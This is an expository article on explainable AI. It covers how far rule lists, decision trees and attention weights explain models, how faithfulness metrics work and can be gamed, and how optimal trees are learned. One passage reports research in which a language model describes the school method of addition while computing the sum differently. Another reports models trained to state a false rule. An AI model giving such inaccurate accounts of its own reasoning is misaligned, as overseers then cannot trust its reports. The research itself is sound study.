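# Transparency and Faithful Explanation in Rule-Based, Tree-Based and Attention-Based Models

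## What it means for a model to explain itself

A machine learning model is a function that a computer program fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. It takes the features of a case, such as a borrower's debts or the words of a film review, and returns an output, such as "refuse" or "negative". Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to give people the reasons for such outputs. Much of its work deals with black boxes, which are models too large or complex to read. But people have long held that rule lists, decision trees and attention networks need no extra work to explain, because the explanation comes with the model.

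A rule pairs a set of conditions with an output, and it fires on a case that meets every condition. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) defines a rule set as an unordered collection of such rules, plus a default output for cases on which none of them fires. If two rules with different outputs fire on the same case, the rule set also needs a way to break the tie. A rule list avoids ties by ordering its rules, so that the first one that fires determines the output. In both kinds of model, the rule that fired serves as the explanation. An explanation such as "Refused: debt above 40% of income" is short, and an applicant can check it against her own records.

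Each internal node of a decision tree tests a condition, and the result determines the next node, until the case reaches a leaf that holds the output. Every case reaches exactly one leaf, so one can rewrite the tree as a set of if-then rules, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes. The explanation for a case is its path, meaning the conditions it met from root to leaf. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) observes that people have called trees interpretable on this ground for at least two decades, but disputes that view.

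Attention networks are neural networks, which work by layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers (vectors). The network turns each input, such as each word of a text, into a vector. An attention layer then multiplies every vector by a weight and adds up the results. These attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so they look like shares of importance, and people often present them by shading each word by its weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, show such a heatmap for a hostile film review in which the word "waste" stands out. Concluding that "waste" made the verdict negative assumes that inputs with high weights are responsible for the output. As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested this assumption.

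Each family supplies something that looks like a reason, which may or may not tell a reader what the model used. The answer may also bear on whether the family should be used in a hospital, a bank or a benefits office. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions call for transparent models, and lenders can be legally required to explain a refusal, so the meanings of "transparent" and "explain" matter, but there is no agreed test for either. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) complain in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that the field treats regression models and decision trees as explainable by axiom, and that an auditor cannot apply "we know it when we see it" as a standard.

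Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has three or more late payments or whose debt is above 40% of income, and accepts everybody else. Ana has no late payments and debt equal to 45% of income. Ben has four late payments and debt equal to 50% of income. The lender refuses them both.

### Three senses of transparency

A model is transparent to the degree that a person can read it and see how it turns inputs into an output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses of transparency.

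The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The lender's policy meets this standard easily. Models become harder to simulate as they grow, and for trees the difficulty also depends on the task. Following a single case through a balanced tree of a thousand nodes takes about ten steps, but understanding the whole tree requires reading all thousand nodes.

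Decomposability is a weaker requirement, that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning one can put into words. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might pick out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model built on anonymised or heavily engineered features fails this test however small it is. The meanings can also be less stable than they seem. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

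The last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these senses as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too neat, because a person can run a four-node tree by hand without knowing what any node means if its features are named V1 to V4. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) instead sort models by their main form of transparency. They class decision trees as simulatable, and linear models and explainable boosting machines as decomposable. Explainable boosting machines are boosted trees limited to one or two features each, so a person can plot the whole model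 as curves and surfaces.

Their list unsurprisingly excludes attention networks, since nobody can run a network of useful size by hand and the individual numbers in its vectors have no plain meaning. Attention weights are a readable part of a model that is otherwise hard to read, so the claim to transparency was always narrower for attention than for trees and rules. But transparency also depends on size, and Lipton warned that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

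### Explanations read from the model and explanations made afterwards

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, rather than from reading the model itself. One common method fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people read in its place. Another gives each feature an attribution, a number for its share in the output. These methods let the original model stay as complex and accurate as it was. However, Lipton warns that people may end up optimising, intentionally or not, for "misleading but plausible explanations".

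The rule that fired, the path through the tree and the attention weights are all intrinsic explanations. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a method as intrinsic if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The lender's threshold is such a component, because Ana gets her loan if it is raised from 40% to 50%. Attention weights are also part of the computation, since the layer multiplies by them, but it takes experiments to find out how much altering them changes the output.

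Billa and colleagues hold that a model that is transparent by design guarantees an explanation that exactly matches its internal logic. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, hold that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until it is verified, and that such explanations should face the same tests as post hoc ones. They use attention as an example of a mechanism whose claim to be interpretable had been challenged.

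Both positions are partly right about trees. The path is exactly what the tree computed, so it is more faithful than any surrogate. But it may still be a poor explanation of why a particular case got its output, because some of the conditions along the path may have made no difference.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what the model actually used to produce its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination of the two properties, because she acts on reasons she wrongly believes the model used.

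Arithmetic supplies a real case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the company followed the internal computation by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths. One produces a rough estimate of the sum, another works out the last digit precisely, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked how the model had got its answer, the reply described the method that schools teach, with the carried 1. The company's suggested reason is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to do addition separately, with no such guide. (Its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the account of the two paths is itself incomplete.)

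The stated method poorly describes what happened inside the model, but a reader would have no reason to suspect this, because the method is familiar and correctly gives 95.

Explanations of this sort are not all bad. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could use a language model's explanations to predict its behaviour. It counted an explanation as highly misleading if the explanation led all of those models to the wrong answer. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, compared with about 15% from two very small models.

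Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong output can also have a faithful explanation. If the lender had typed 4% into its program instead of 40%, "debt above 4% of income" would be a faithful explanation of many unreasonable refusals. Somebody would see that the rule was absurd and fix the program, whereas a more sensible-looking explanation would hide the mistake.

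Usefulness is a third, separate quality. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists it as utility, alongside the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but they would not learn which words the model relied on.

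Fidelity is the term most easily mistaken for faithfulness. It measures how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour, for instance as the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model. Suppose the lender keeps its policy secret, and an outsider fits a surrogate that refuses everyone with debt above 40% and ignores late payments. If 4 in every 100 applicants have debt of 40% or less but three or more late payments, the surrogate gives the lender's answer for the other 96. Its fidelity is therefore 96%, even though it omits the rule on late payments, which is half of the policy.

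Even perfect fidelity does not establish faithfulness unless we assume that two models which give the same outputs reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind much of the field's testing. The addition example is a counterexample, because the school method and the model's own method both give 95 but reach it differently.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation does not match the model. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and set of inputs.

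### Sufficient reasons

For a model as small as the lender's, there is an exact way to say which inputs a decision rested on. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of an input's feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. "Smallest" here means that one cannot drop any value from the set and keep the guarantee; the same case may have several such sets, of different sizes. Write κ for the model, v for the case and c for its output. A set S of features is then sufficient when

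for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

and it is a sufficient reason when no smaller set inside S also passes. Siala and colleagues, like much of the formal literature, use the name abductive explanation, and older papers have "PI-explanation". *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) confirms that all three names refer to the same thing.

With her debt at 45%, the lender would refuse Ana however many late payments she had, so her debt is sufficient for the refusal. Her record of zero late payments is not sufficient, because the lender would accept her with the same record and a debt of 30%. Her debt and record together also guarantee the refusal, but the record isn't needed, so her debt is the only sufficient reason.

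Ben's refusal has two sufficient reasons, his four late payments and his debt. Either one guarantees a refusal regardless of the other. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) works through a similar example about college admissions and reserves the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. By that standard, the lender refused Ana because of her debt, but we can't say it refused Ben because of any single feature. If Ana brings her debt down to 35%, she gets the loan. If the lender tells Ben only about his debt, the explanation is true, but he could pay down the same amount and be refused again.

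Under this policy, a sufficient reason for an acceptance contains more values than one for a rejection. If an accepted applicant has one late payment and debt of 30%, the sufficient reason contains both values, since a change in either could have led to a rejection.

This standard does not depend on anyone's sense of what sounds right, and we can check a rule, a path or a set of weights against it. However, *ReasonX* (2026), which prefers to explain a tree's output by the path, objects that sufficient reasons require a complete case. If the lender knew only that Ana had no late payments, its policy would not yet produce a decision, so there would be no decision for a sufficient reason to guarantee. *ReasonX* adds that computing sufficient reasons is in general intractable.

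The definition is also limited because it mentions only inputs and outputs, so two programs that make the same decisions by different steps have the same sufficient reasons. For example, a model's answer to 36 + 59 depends on both numbers, however it adds them. Merry and colleagues similarly say that attention and attribution methods give the relative importance of features without showing how the model uses them. Knowing the inputs may be enough for Ana, who wants to know what to change, but an auditor who cannot test every possible applicant also needs to know something about the steps.

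## How the faithfulness of an explanation is measured

We can work out by hand what made the lender refuse Ana, because its whole policy fits in a sentence. For larger models this is usually impossible, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Some tests compare the model's outputs with those of a stand-in model. Others remove parts of the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Still others use models whose reasons the researchers already know, sometimes because they planted them. Any of these tests can give a bad explanation a good score, and some can also give a good explanation a bad score.

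### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

For a surrogate g of a model f, the formula for fidelity is

fidelity = (number of test inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of test inputs)

Fidelity takes little computation and can be measured for any model, since it needs only outputs. The earlier surrogate ignored late payments but used debt, and a surrogate that uses neither can score almost as high. Suppose the lender refuses 30 of 100 applicants, and an outsider with no data on debts or late payments fits a surrogate that refuses anyone with less than a month's income in savings. People with heavy debts tend to have little saved, so the surrogate refuses 27 of the same 30 people, plus 2 of the 70 whom the lender accepted. It disagrees with the lender about 5 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, even though the lender doesn't use savings in its decisions.

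If Ana takes the surrogate as an explanation and saves two months' income while her debt stays at 45%, the surrogate will accept her but the lender will refuse her again. The 95% figure depended on savings and debt being correlated among those 100 applicants, and Ana no longer fits that pattern. A tester could expose the mistake by varying savings and debt independently, but would have to invent applicants of a kind that is rare in the data.

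### Removing what the explanation highlights

Two widely used scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. Agreement with those marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark compares the model's confidence before and after cutting the text. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on text x, and r for the words that the explanation highlights. Then

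comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives a 0.90 probability that a film review is negative. Removing the words that the explanation highlights lowers the probability to 0.30, and keeping only those words lowers it to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the right words alone should give nearly the same probability as the full review.

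An attribution gives every word a number, so the tester must decide how many words count as highlighted. *ERASER* takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averages the results. It also scores random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around a single case, had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, against 0.06 for random rankings. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, with a different model, the figures were 0.03 and 0.00. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) warns that both scores can mislead when the test texts come from a different domain than the training texts, and recommends the random comparison there too.

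A good sufficiency score is much weaker than a sufficient reason, despite the similar name, because it is measured on only one altered input, in which everything outside the explanation is deleted.

Ben's refusal shows another difficulty. We can't simply delete a feature from a table of applicants, so "removing" it here means replacing it with a harmless value (no late payments, or debt of 20%). Suppose an explanation names only Ben's debt. If we remove the debt, the lender still refuses him for his late payments, so comprehensiveness is 0, the score of a useless explanation. If we keep the debt and remove the late payments, the lender still refuses him, so sufficiency is 0, which is a perfect score. Neither score alone shows that the explanation was true but incomplete.

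Leave-one-out, the simplest attribution method, does worse. It scores each feature by the effect of removing that feature alone. It works for Ana, because removing her debt gets her the loan. For Ben, removing either his debt or his late payments changes nothing, so both get zero. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could be revealed, which gives Ben's two reasons half the credit each.

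Still, comprehensiveness and sufficiency may be better than the alternatives. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which they identified faithful explanations more effectively than other metrics.

### Predicting the effect of random removals

Comprehensiveness concentrates on the features at the top of the ranking. A broader test removes many random sets of features and checks whether the attributions predict what happens. If aᵢ is the attribution of feature i and S is the set removed, then

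predicted effect = sum of aᵢ over all i in S

actual effect = m(x) − m(x without S)

and the score is the correlation between the two over all the sets. Suppose three random removals from a review have predicted effects of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 and actual effects of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.60. The correlation is above 0.99. It would be the same if somebody doubled every attribution, so the score shows whether the effects rise and fall together and ignores whether their sizes are right.

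The sum in the first formula is also a strong assumption, because it requires the effects of removing reasons to be additive. With half credit for each of Ben's two reasons, the predicted effect of removing his debt is 0.5, but the actual effect is 0. Removing both reasons has a predicted and an actual effect of 1. No pair of credits could predict the effects of all these removals correctly, because the effects aren't additive.

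Attributions can find words that matter and still be nearly useless for predicting what a particular removal will do. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited typed decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, additive attributions fitted to the model's probabilities explained a median of about 3% of the (weighted) variation across removals. Yet on one of the models, the same kind of attribution had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 on this task, against 0.16 for random rankings.

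A simpler version removes one feature at a time and correlates the size of each resulting change with the size of the feature's weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that this ignores direction, since a word with a large positive weight may push the model away from its answer. Their test removes the feature with the largest weight and counts a violation if the model's confidence moves the wrong way. Across nine explanation methods and nine datasets, most methods had a problem with violations, and raw attention weights were the worst. The correlation, comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures all failed to detect this problem. The violation test is also narrow because it checks only one feature per case.

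### The objection that altered inputs are unfamiliar

Every removal test relies on the model's output for inputs it would not normally receive, such as a review with a tenth of its words cut out or, stranger still, the cut words alone. If the model's confidence drops, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may just handle broken text badly.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that faithfulness scores can be raised without changing a model's predictions or highlights on intact texts. They trained a detector to distinguish intact texts, texts without their highlighted words, and highlighted words alone, and put it in front of an ordinary classifier. For an intact text, the combined system returned the classifier's usual output. It returned zero confidence in the original answer when the highlighted words were removed,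 and full confidence when given only those words. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 of the best method without the detector.

Nobody suggests that ordinary models contain such a detector, but the experiment shows that these scores can change greatly while everything a user would see stays the same. A high score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness when somebody has optimised for it. Explanation methods that work by removing features, such as LIME, have the same weakness. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work in which LIME no longer ranked a sensitive feature first, even though the specially built classifier relied on it.

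The removal method affects the score even without deliberate manipulation. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, the comprehensiveness of one set of rankings fell from 0.66 to 0.60. He attributes such drops to the symbol's absence from the models' pre-training.

Retraining is one way to make the altered inputs resemble the data the model was trained on. The tester removes the supposedly important features from both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy it loses. But, as Hsia and colleagues point out, the new model is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose we delete debt from the lender's records and retrain. The new model may use savings instead and lose little accuracy, which would make debt look unimportant even if the old model had relied on it completely.

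Another approach masks random parts of the texts during training, so that the model has already seen masked texts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this during fine-tuning and then used a statistical test to look for masked texts that were still unlike the training data. Only models trained with masking passed consistently, with a few exceptions when the whole text was masked. The test can reject the claim that an input is like the training data but can't confirm it. Training with masking is probably the most direct answer to the objection, but it requires control over training, which an outside auditor of a finished model doesn't have.

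Measures that use masking during training can also be gamed. A related approach passes the highlighted words to a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. This is meant to detect highlighters that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. However, Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that still got optimal scores.

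A gentler removal test blanks out words at random, keeping each one with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours methods that assign high scores, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while several standard methods kept about 20. As expected, the random scores beat those methods on the sufficiency version of the test.

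Their remedy is to adjust each method's scores until all methods keep the same expected share of words. With scores s₁ to sₘ between 0 and 1 and a target share π, they find the power α for which

(s₁^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For instance, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 keep 60% of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.16, which keep 40%, and the words' ranking is unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%. When the amounts kept were equal, the methods beat random scores only if the test kept more than about half of the text. This result is discouraging for the methods, although it might just mean that the model needs context to do the task at all. The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with blanked-out words may still differ from natural text.

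### Tests with a known answer

If researchers already know what a model uses, they can compare the explanation with the truth directly. Transparent models make this possible. Researchers have trained 35 of them (decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers) on 14 public tabular datasets, and scored four post hoc methods against them. For a tree, the true features were those on the path. For a regression, they were the features with the largest coefficients. The scores were

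precision = share of the features named by the explanation that are true features

recall = share of the true features that the explanation names

LIME and SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values) generally had high precision but low to moderate recall. The features they ranked highest usually mattered, but they missed others that also mattered. None of the four methods ranked the full set of features well. Results also varied by model type. SHAP was very precise on trees but poor on regressions. LIME was better on linear regressions, where its precision fell below 0.5 on only two of the seven datasets, and worse on naive Bayes.

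Another of the methods explained each model through a random forest tuned to imitate its outputs. The explanations scored low to moderate on every measure, partly because the method sometimes found none that met its own threshold. Measuring only surrogate fidelity would not have revealed this, because the forests imitated the models fairly well.

These scores depend on how a true feature is defined. If the lender's policy is written as a tree that tests late payments first and debt second, Ana's path contains both features. An explanation that names only her debt then has a recall of one half, even though her debt is the only sufficient reason for her refusal. Some of the low recall on trees may therefore reflect conditions on the path that did not affect the decision. The regressions have a similar problem. SHAP multiplies a coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and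 the average, so a feature with a large coefficient gets zero if the applicant's value is average. A low faithfulness score doesn't make SHAP wrong, because SHAP measures something other than the size of the coefficient.

Planting a rule gives the tester more control. Delaunay took routine medical notes that the models would not normally class as urgent, added harmless code words such as "saffron", and instructed the models to class any note containing a certain code word as an emergency. In other versions, the rule required either of two words, any of three, or two words together. He explained only cases in which the model had followed the rule, using six models and roughly 80 evaluations per version. Precision here is the share of the k top-ranked words that were real triggers, where k is the number of triggers.

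| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Both of two words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

All the methods work when the model has one reason, or when it has two and needs both. When either reason is enough, leave-one-out fails much as it did for Ben. Its score doesn't fall to zero, because the model outputs a probability, which still changes slightly when one reason is removed. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two cues lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, although the underlying evidence, measured in log-odds, falls from 4.5 to 2.8.

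Redundancy is also common where no rule was planted. One of his notes describes a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model assigns a probability close to 1 that it is an emergency. Removing any single word changes that probability by less than 0.01, and leave-one-out ranks "glasses" (the patient wears them for reading) among the five most important words.

Good attributions still don't distinguish "either" from "both", since the two words get equal credit in each case. That takes a measure of interaction. Let v be 1 if the lender refuses and 0 if it accepts, with only the named features left at Ben's values:

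v(debt and late payments) − v(debt) − v(late payments) + v(neither) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

If the lender refused only people with both problems, the result would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. Delaunay found that the sign of this quantity identified the planted rule in 98% to 100% of cases. He also gave four other language models such signs along with ordinary attributions, and had them predict one model's decisions on 55 new cases. The best predictor's accuracy rose from 80% to 98%, and another improved about as much, but the remaining two barely changed.

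The rules in this audit were instructions in the prompt, and a model that follows an instruction may work differently from one that has learned a rule through training. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions according to random decision trees, each using one to four of ten input fields. A separate language model saw ten decisions, with or without the output of an explanation tool, and had to predict the rest. The comparison without a tool is valuable because an explanation may seem informative when the examples alone would have been enough.

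When the models had learned to give no reasons, predictions were 75.0% accurate without a tool and 79.7% accurate with the best attribution method, which uses gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input). Other tools for inspecting the network's internals gave no reliable benefit. The models' stated reasons improved predictions more than any tool when Zhong and colleagues had trained the models to state the true rule, but made predictions slightly worse when the models had been trained to state a false one.

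The best attribution method helped much more with identifying the right fields than with predicting decisions. For rules that used four fields, it raised the score for naming the fields from 34% to 57%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, not far above guessing. The predictor often identified a field that mattered but not the threshold at which the decision changed.

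## Rule lists, rule sets and single decision trees

A lender can write the same policy as a rule list, a rule set or a decision tree, and the choice affects what an applicant learns about a refusal. As a list, the loan policy reads:

1. If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is above 40% of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

Ana has no late payments, so the second rule decides her case and her explanation is her debt. The first rule decides Ben's case, so his explanation is his late payments. If the lender swapped the first two rules, no applicant's decision would change, but Ben's explanation would become his debt.

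In a rule set, the two refusal rules are unordered, and acceptance is the default. Both rules apply to Ben, but they agree, so there is no conflict. A conflict could arise if the lender added the rule "If savings exceed a year's income, accept". An applicant with large savings and large debts would then meet one rule for refusal and one for acceptance, and the program would have to choose between them, perhaps by a vote or by preferring the rule that did better on past cases. The chosen rule would be only part of the explanation, because the applicant also met a rule with the opposite output.

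Without a default rule, a rule set may also leave some inputs unmatched, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet*. They knew of no rigorous method for learning a rule set that gives exactly one answer for every possible input. One earlier method checked for conflicting rules only on the cases in the dataset, so new cases could still trigger conflicts.

Trees have neither problem, because every applicant follows exactly one path. If the root tests for late payments and the next node tests debt, the paths are:

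- three or more late payments: refuse
- fewer than three late payments and debt above 40%: refuse
- fewer than three late payments and debt of 40% or less: accept

However, Ana's explanation now begins with "fewer than three late payments", a point in her favour that had no effect on her refusal.

### Growing a tree one split at a time

Learning algorithms usually build such models from past cases, and they commonly build trees greedily. At each node, the algorithm tries every available test, keeps the one that best separates the outputs, and repeats this on the two resulting groups without revising earlier choices. It stops when a group is pure or too small, and may then prune branches that add little. CART and C4.5, the classic tree-learning algorithms, work this way.

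CART scores a group by its Gini impurity, the chance of mislabelling a random member if we also draw the label at random from the group. If a share p of the group are refusals, then

impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose the algorithm learns from 100 of the lender's past decisions, of which 30 were refusals. The impurity at the start is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Of the refused applicants, 26 had debt above 40%, and the other 4 had low debt but at least three late payments. A test on debt creates a group of 26 applicants, all refused, with impurity 0, and a group of 74 with 4 refusals, whose impurity is 2 × 4/74 × 70/74 = 0.102. The average impurity after the split, weighted by group size, is 0.26 × 0 + 0.74 × 0.102 = 0.076.

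| Test | Applicants who meet it | Everybody else | Weighted impurity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 40% | 26 refused, 0 accepted | 4 refused, 70 accepted | 0.076 | 0.344 |
| Savings below a month's income | 27 refused, 2 accepted | 3 refused, 68 accepted | 0.095 | 0.325 |
| Three or more late payments | 10 refused, 0 accepted | 20 refused, 70 accepted | 0.311 | 0.109 |

Debt gives a slightly better split, so it becomes the root. Among the remaining 74 applicants, the test on late payments separates the 4 refusals from the 70 acceptances, so the tree reproduces all 100 decisions.

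Greedy search fails when features matter only in combination. A lender might refuse anyone who wants to borrow in a different currency from the one they earn in. If all four combinations of euros and dollars are equally common, the lender refuses half of the applicants who earn in each currency and half of those who want to borrow in each. Splitting on the currency of income or the currency of the loan alone doesn't reduce impurity, so a greedy algorithm finds no benefit in either split, although the two together would decide every case.

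*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that on some datasets a greedy tree does barely better than guessing, while a method that looks further ahead is almost always right. The gap is usually smaller on real data. The paper cites comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by an average of one to two percentage points, though by as much as ten on some datasets.

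### Searching for the best list or tree

A greedy algorithm also gives no sign of how much better another tree could have been. Optimal methods do, because they search for the model with the best possible score and prove that they have found it. For rule lists, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm called CORELS, which minimises

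score = share of training cases that the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The score includes a penalty of λ for each rule except the default. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. The loan list above makes no mistakes and has two rules besides the default, so it scores 0.02.

Trying every list is out of the question, since 100 candidate rules make about 9 billion different lists of five. CORELS instead uses branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, and abandons a beginning once it can prove that no continuation will beat the best list found so far. This works because the first rule that fires decides a case, so later rules can never correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Any list that starts with a given beginning must therefore score at least

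bound = share of training cases that the beginning gets wrong + λ × number of rules in it

Some lists begin with the rule "If savings are below a month's income, refuse". This rule wrongly refuses 2 of the 100 applicants, so the bound for these lists is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. CORELS already has a list that scores 0.02, so it can discard every list that begins with this rule without evaluating any of them.

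Further bounds shrink the search. A rule that decides less than a fraction λ of the cases can't belong to an optimal list, because dropping it would reduce the length penalty by more than it could increase the error. When several orders of the same rules decide the same cases, CORELS keeps only the most accurate one. Without this step, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of realistic size. With hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

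On the loan data, however, CORELS would return a different list from the one above, because its candidate rules can combine several conditions: "If debt is 40% or less and there are fewer than three late payments, accept; otherwise, refuse." This list makes no mistakes and scores 0.01, because the score adds λ for each rule, however many conditions the rule contains. No list with any rules can score lower, and the list with only a default scores 0.30, so this list is optimal for accuracy and length. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but Ana and Ben now both fall through to the default. The default has no conditions, so the list gives no reason to the people it refuses.

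For trees, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced GOSDT, which charges for leaves instead of rules:

score = share of training cases that the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

At λ = 0.01, the full loan tree has three leaves and no mistakes, and scores 0.03. A tree that tests only debt has two leaves and 4 mistakes, and scores 0.06. If we raise λ to 0.05, the scores become 0.15 and 0.14, so we choose the smaller tree, which has no rule on late payments. A penalty on size can make a tree easier to read by removing a rule that mattered to a few applicants.

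Finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset. GOSDT makes the search manageable by treating each group of cases that could reach a node as a subproblem with its own best subtree, and by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the best score for each. With λ = 0.01 again, splitting on savings at the root produces two groups that each contain both refusals and acceptances. Each group adds at least 0.02 to the score if it is split into two or more leaves, and at least 0.03 if it is left as a single leaf with mistakes, so any tree with savings at the root scores at least 0.04. A tree with debt at the root scores 0.03, so GOSDT can rule out savings at the root without growing any branches beneath it.

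GOSDT identifies a subproblem by the cases in it, not by the tests that led to it. Testing late payments and then debt can produce the same group of applicants as testing debt and then late payments, and GOSDT solves for that group only once. If a user stops the search early, GOSDT reports how far the current tree might be from the optimum.

Optimal trees can be much smaller than greedy ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows two trees for Monk 2, a classic test dataset. The tree from CART has 16 leaves, and the tree from GOSDT has 9. At the time, optimal methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features in about ten minutes. Those tens of features may represent only a few numerical ones, because a numerical feature such as debt becomes a separate yes/no feature for every threshold the tree might use.

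Much of the work since then has been about speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) narrowed GOSDT's search using guesses from a larger model made of many small trees. On two datasets, this method was about as accurate as a commercial optimal-tree product and generally reached the same accuracy sooner.

Babbar and colleagues noticed that near-optimal trees tend to make greedy choices close to their leaves, where few cases and few splits remain. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly near the root and assumes greedy splits below. It can then replace the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. In experiments with trees up to five levels deep, SPLIT searched the first two levels thoroughly. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds and SPLIT around 10, with similar scores on test data. A variant that looks ahead only one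 level at a time took about a second.

Like SPLIT, some of the newest methods give up the guarantee of an optimal tree. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) builds on an existing optimal method but uses a reduced set of features and cases. Its trees are optimal among those it considers, but it may not consider the best splits in the full data. It ran faster than the full method on trees of two to four levels, and still returned trees at greater depths, where methods that use all the features ran short of time or memory. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) addresses numerical features, and *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) addresses deep trees.

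### Whether the fired rule is the explanation

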